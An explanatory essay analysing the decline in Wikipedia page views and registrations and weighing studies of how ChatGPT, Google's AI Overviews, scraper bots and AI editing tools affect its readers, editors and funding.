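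Very few readers become editors. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, counted by device, and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. If the ratio stayed the same, losing 8% of readers would eventually mean losing about 22,000 editors.

The people who stop visiting may be less likely to edit than those who stay. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, thinks most of the lost visits were quick look-ups of facts such as Tom Cruise's age, and calls the loss "not a disaster", according to 97th Floor's *How the Most Trusted Page on the Internet is Tackling AI*. But some editors may have started by looking up a fact and finding it wrong.

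### The fall in page views

In May 2025, the Foundation's chief executive, Maryana Iskander, said that Wikipedia's page views had not yet shown signs of decline (Axios' *Wikipedia weathers AI, political storms* (2025)). Around that time, the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that appeared to be human, mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, reclassified its traffic for March to August, and found that much of the excess in May and June came from bots built to evade detection.

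Excluding those bots, human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months in 2024. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) also reports this figure. The Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

The 8% figure would be too high if the 2024 counts still included disguised bots. For example, if such bots made 3% of the views counted as human that year, the real fall would be about 5%. Bots that the Foundation missed in 2025 would make the 8% figure too low.

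No full-year figure for 2026 is available yet, but the Foundation expects further losses. Its draft plan describes traffic from Google as in "structural decline", and one target is to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026). The Foundation says nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google, while industry estimates of the share from all search engines are 70–80%. A 10% drop in search traffic would reduce total visits by about 7–9% if nothing else changed.

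Some subjects have lost many more readers. Loess (2026) reports in *Wikipedia pageviews in R* that statistics articles lost more than half their readers in four years. Chatbots may be part of the reason, since they are good at explaining concepts like standard deviation, but a fall in one subject doesn't establish the cause.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Pageviews for some Wikipedia articles were falling long before chatbots. According to *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, views of articles on colours had been declining since early 2013, and views of those on the most populous countries since 2010. Those counts left out the mobile site, so some readers may have switched to phones.

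Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, compares 2016 with 2025 in an essay in The Signpost (2026), which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude. Annual page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9%, from 194 billion to 177 billion, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. New registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 to 202,000 a month.

The drop in registrations is the more worrying of the two for the supply of human text. But a steady decline of 5% a year from 2016 would produce a fall of about 37%, so the drop could have happened without a sudden change after ChatGPT's release. Henner mainly blames a generational shift away from searching and reading articles, and says AI sped up the decline but didn't start it.

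Edits rose by 37% over the same period, which Henner interprets as a shrinking group of volunteers doing more work. He says he excluded known bots, which matters because approved bots make nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits. But an edit can be a new section or a corrected comma, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that people are writing more. A fall in new accounts also doesn't prove that the number of active editors is falling, since existing editors may stay longer.

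### ChatGPT's effect across languages

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it. One method, called difference-in-differences, compares a group that ChatGPT could affect with one that it should affect less:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Here *A* is the affected group, *B* is the comparison group, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after the launch. The method assumes that without ChatGPT both groups would have changed by the same amount.

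Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, made a similar comparison between languages, using data from January 2021 to January 2024. They chose six languages from places where ChatGPT was available (Arabic, English, Italian, Swahili, Swedish and Urdu) and six spoken mainly in countries where it wasn't (Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese). For each language, they estimated the change after ChatGPT's launch, allowing for long-term trends and the time of year.

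Page views rose in five of the six languages with ChatGPT, by 7.5% (English) to 18.3% (Arabic), and fell by 8.5% in Swahili. Among the languages without ChatGPT, they rose in five, by 12.9% to 30.3%, and did not change significantly in Russian. The average increase was about 8% with ChatGPT and 15% without it. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed growth, but the results vary so much within each group that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't adjust for national events, such as elections, that affect what people look up.

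The study found no clear effect on editing. After the launch, edits rose by about 24% in Arabic, fell by about 22% in Urdu, and did not change significantly in most other languages. The estimate for English was a 5% rise, but its p-value implies a 95% range from a 9% fall to a 21% rise. The study could therefore have missed a drop in English editing as large as the later 8% drop in views.

King's College London announced the published study in October 2025 under the headline *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers*. The Foundation reported its 8% fall that same month. The study's data end in January 2024, so the two findings don't conflict.

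### Articles that ChatGPT could replace

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, argue that totals for a whole edition hide differences between articles. They studied 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5 write an article from each title, then scored how close it was in meaning to the real one. They classed the half that GPT-3.5 imitated best as "similar" articles, which ChatGPT should be better able to replace, and used the rest as the comparison group.

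In the year after ChatGPT's launch, similar articles up to six months old had about 29,000 fewer views a month than the trend in the comparison group would predict. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that result wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. For articles older than ten months, the effect on edits was close to zero. The paper's abstract overstates the evidence for a decline in editing.

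The gap in views arose because views of the comparison articles rose while views of the similar articles changed little. If views of similar articles stay at 100 and views of comparison articles go from 100 to 130, the formula gives an effect of −30, even though the similar articles lost no views. ChatGPT may have kept views of the similar articles from rising too, or something else may have raised interest in the comparison articles.

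Big news stories in 2023 are one possible explanation. An article created in spring 2023 has no views from before ChatGPT's launch, so the test on new articles mostly compares one set of articles with a different, later set. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it would have been bad at imitating articles on later events. A few big stories could have raised views in the comparison group without ChatGPT having any effect.

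The two studies disagree mostly about reading. English Wikipedia could have gained views overall, as Reeves and colleagues found, while articles that ChatGPT could replace gained fewer than others. Neither study shows that people edited less because of ChatGPT.

### Google's AI summaries

Newer work examines AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024 and began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare search visits to English Wikipedia with visits to the same articles in German and French. Their data ran from December 2023 to December 2024 and included about 500,000 pairs of articles for each comparison.

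| Comparison | English articles | Articles in the other language | Relative change in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| English and French | −15.8% | −11.5% | −4.82% |

The last column gives the ratio of the shares of traffic that remained in the two languages. For English and German, this is 0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945, a relative loss of about 5.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Only about 40% of its traffic comes from the United States, so if the summaries had affected only American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. Google extended the summaries to other countries later in 2024, so the American loss was probably smaller.

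Search visits also fell in German and French, by most of the amount they fell in English. Some of this shared drop may be seasonal, because the earlier period ran from December to April and the later one from May to December. The sample also included only articles with at least ten search visits in every month of the earlier period, which favours articles that were unusually popular then. A general move to chatbots could have contributed too, but the method can't measure anything that affected all three languages equally.

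The size of the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. Compared with Japanese, English search visits fell by 16.5%, three times as much. That comparison covers only the first few months, and the researchers use it only to support the direction of the effect. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes their measure of search referrals.

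| Study | Comparison group | Effect on reading | Effect on editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves and colleagues | Languages from countries without ChatGPT | Views rose in most languages, but less where ChatGPT was available | No clear effect |
| Lyu and colleagues | English articles that GPT-3.5 imitated badly | Views of similar articles fell relative to the others | Possible relative fall for new articles |
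| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | The same articles in German and French | Search visits to English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others | Not measured |

### Summaries, chatbots or video

The 5% loss from Google's summaries can't be subtracted from the 8% fall in page views. The Foundation compared 2025 with 2024, and American users had the summaries for much of the 2024 period, so the 2024 figures already included part of their initial effect. Some of the later fall could have come from the summaries' launch in Europe in 2025.

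The Foundation also blames social media, including video platforms where younger people look for information. Henner makes a similar argument, but neither estimates how many visits Wikipedia has lost to video. A gradual move to video would probably affect English, German and French Wikipedia together, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison would mostly remove its effect. Their result is good evidence that summaries reduced visits, but it provides little evidence about video's effect.

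They also cite a two-week field experiment with 1,000 people in which Google's summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. With these two studies, the case against search summaries is stronger than the case against video or stand-alone chatbots. Researchers could also check whether visits to German and French Wikipedia dropped when the summaries reached German- and French-speaking countries in 2025.

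Evidence of harm to editing is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages Wikipedia's contributors, but they do not test this. Volunteers may respond more slowly than readers. The two studies that measured editing followed it for only about a year after ChatGPT's launch.

### Scrapers and paid access

While human visits fall, automated visits cost the Foundation more. Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues, which is about half the number Henner counted for people. According to a Wikimedia Foundation presentation, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which the Foundation keeps in temporary storage called caches. Bots also request obscure pages, which are less likely to be cached and so more often have to come from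 the main data centre.

The Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a *New York Times* article. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so companies pay for fast, reliable access rather than for permission. In its draft plan, the Foundation lists this service, Wikimedia Enterprise, as a source of income it wants to expand.

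Most of Wikipedia's funding still comes from donations. Henner points out that fundraising banners only work if people visit the site, while Wales says many donations come through email campaigns. More income from AI companies could pay for servers and software, but it wouldn't replace the volunteers who write and check articles.

### AI tools for volunteers

AI could also help the remaining volunteers get more done. Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia doesn't trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing articles. Newer models make up less information, but Wales still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). This objection applies less to tools that only suggest what a person should check.

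Volunteers have for years used approved bots to update statistics, fix links and undo vandalism. Reeves and colleagues also cite research on ORES, a system that rates article quality automatically and that editors in several languages have adopted with few changes. They cite a test of SIDE, a tool whose suggested sources did better than the weak citations already on Wikipedia. In another study they cite, Wikipedia's community wanted people to have the final say over AI tools' decisions.

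Those tools are older and narrower than today's chatbots. CLAIRE, the program that searches Wikipedia for contradictions, is better evidence that language models can help editors. People confirmed about half of the contradictions it flagged, so an editor could find many by checking only the flagged statements, though the program may miss others.

A language model can give a bilingual volunteer a usable first draft of a translation, but the case of the paid translators whom English Wikipedia restricted in 2026 shows how unsupported claims get through when people don't check the sources. Because drafting takes less time, people may also publish more text than they can check.

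The Foundation plans tools that suggest suspicious activity for experienced editors to investigate, personalised dashboards for newcomers, and small, guided edits for people on phones. If the number of volunteers fell by 8%, the rest would each have to do about 9% more to keep up. Better tools might make up that difference in routine work such as fighting vandalism, but they would help less with machine-written articles if volunteers still had to read the cited sources.
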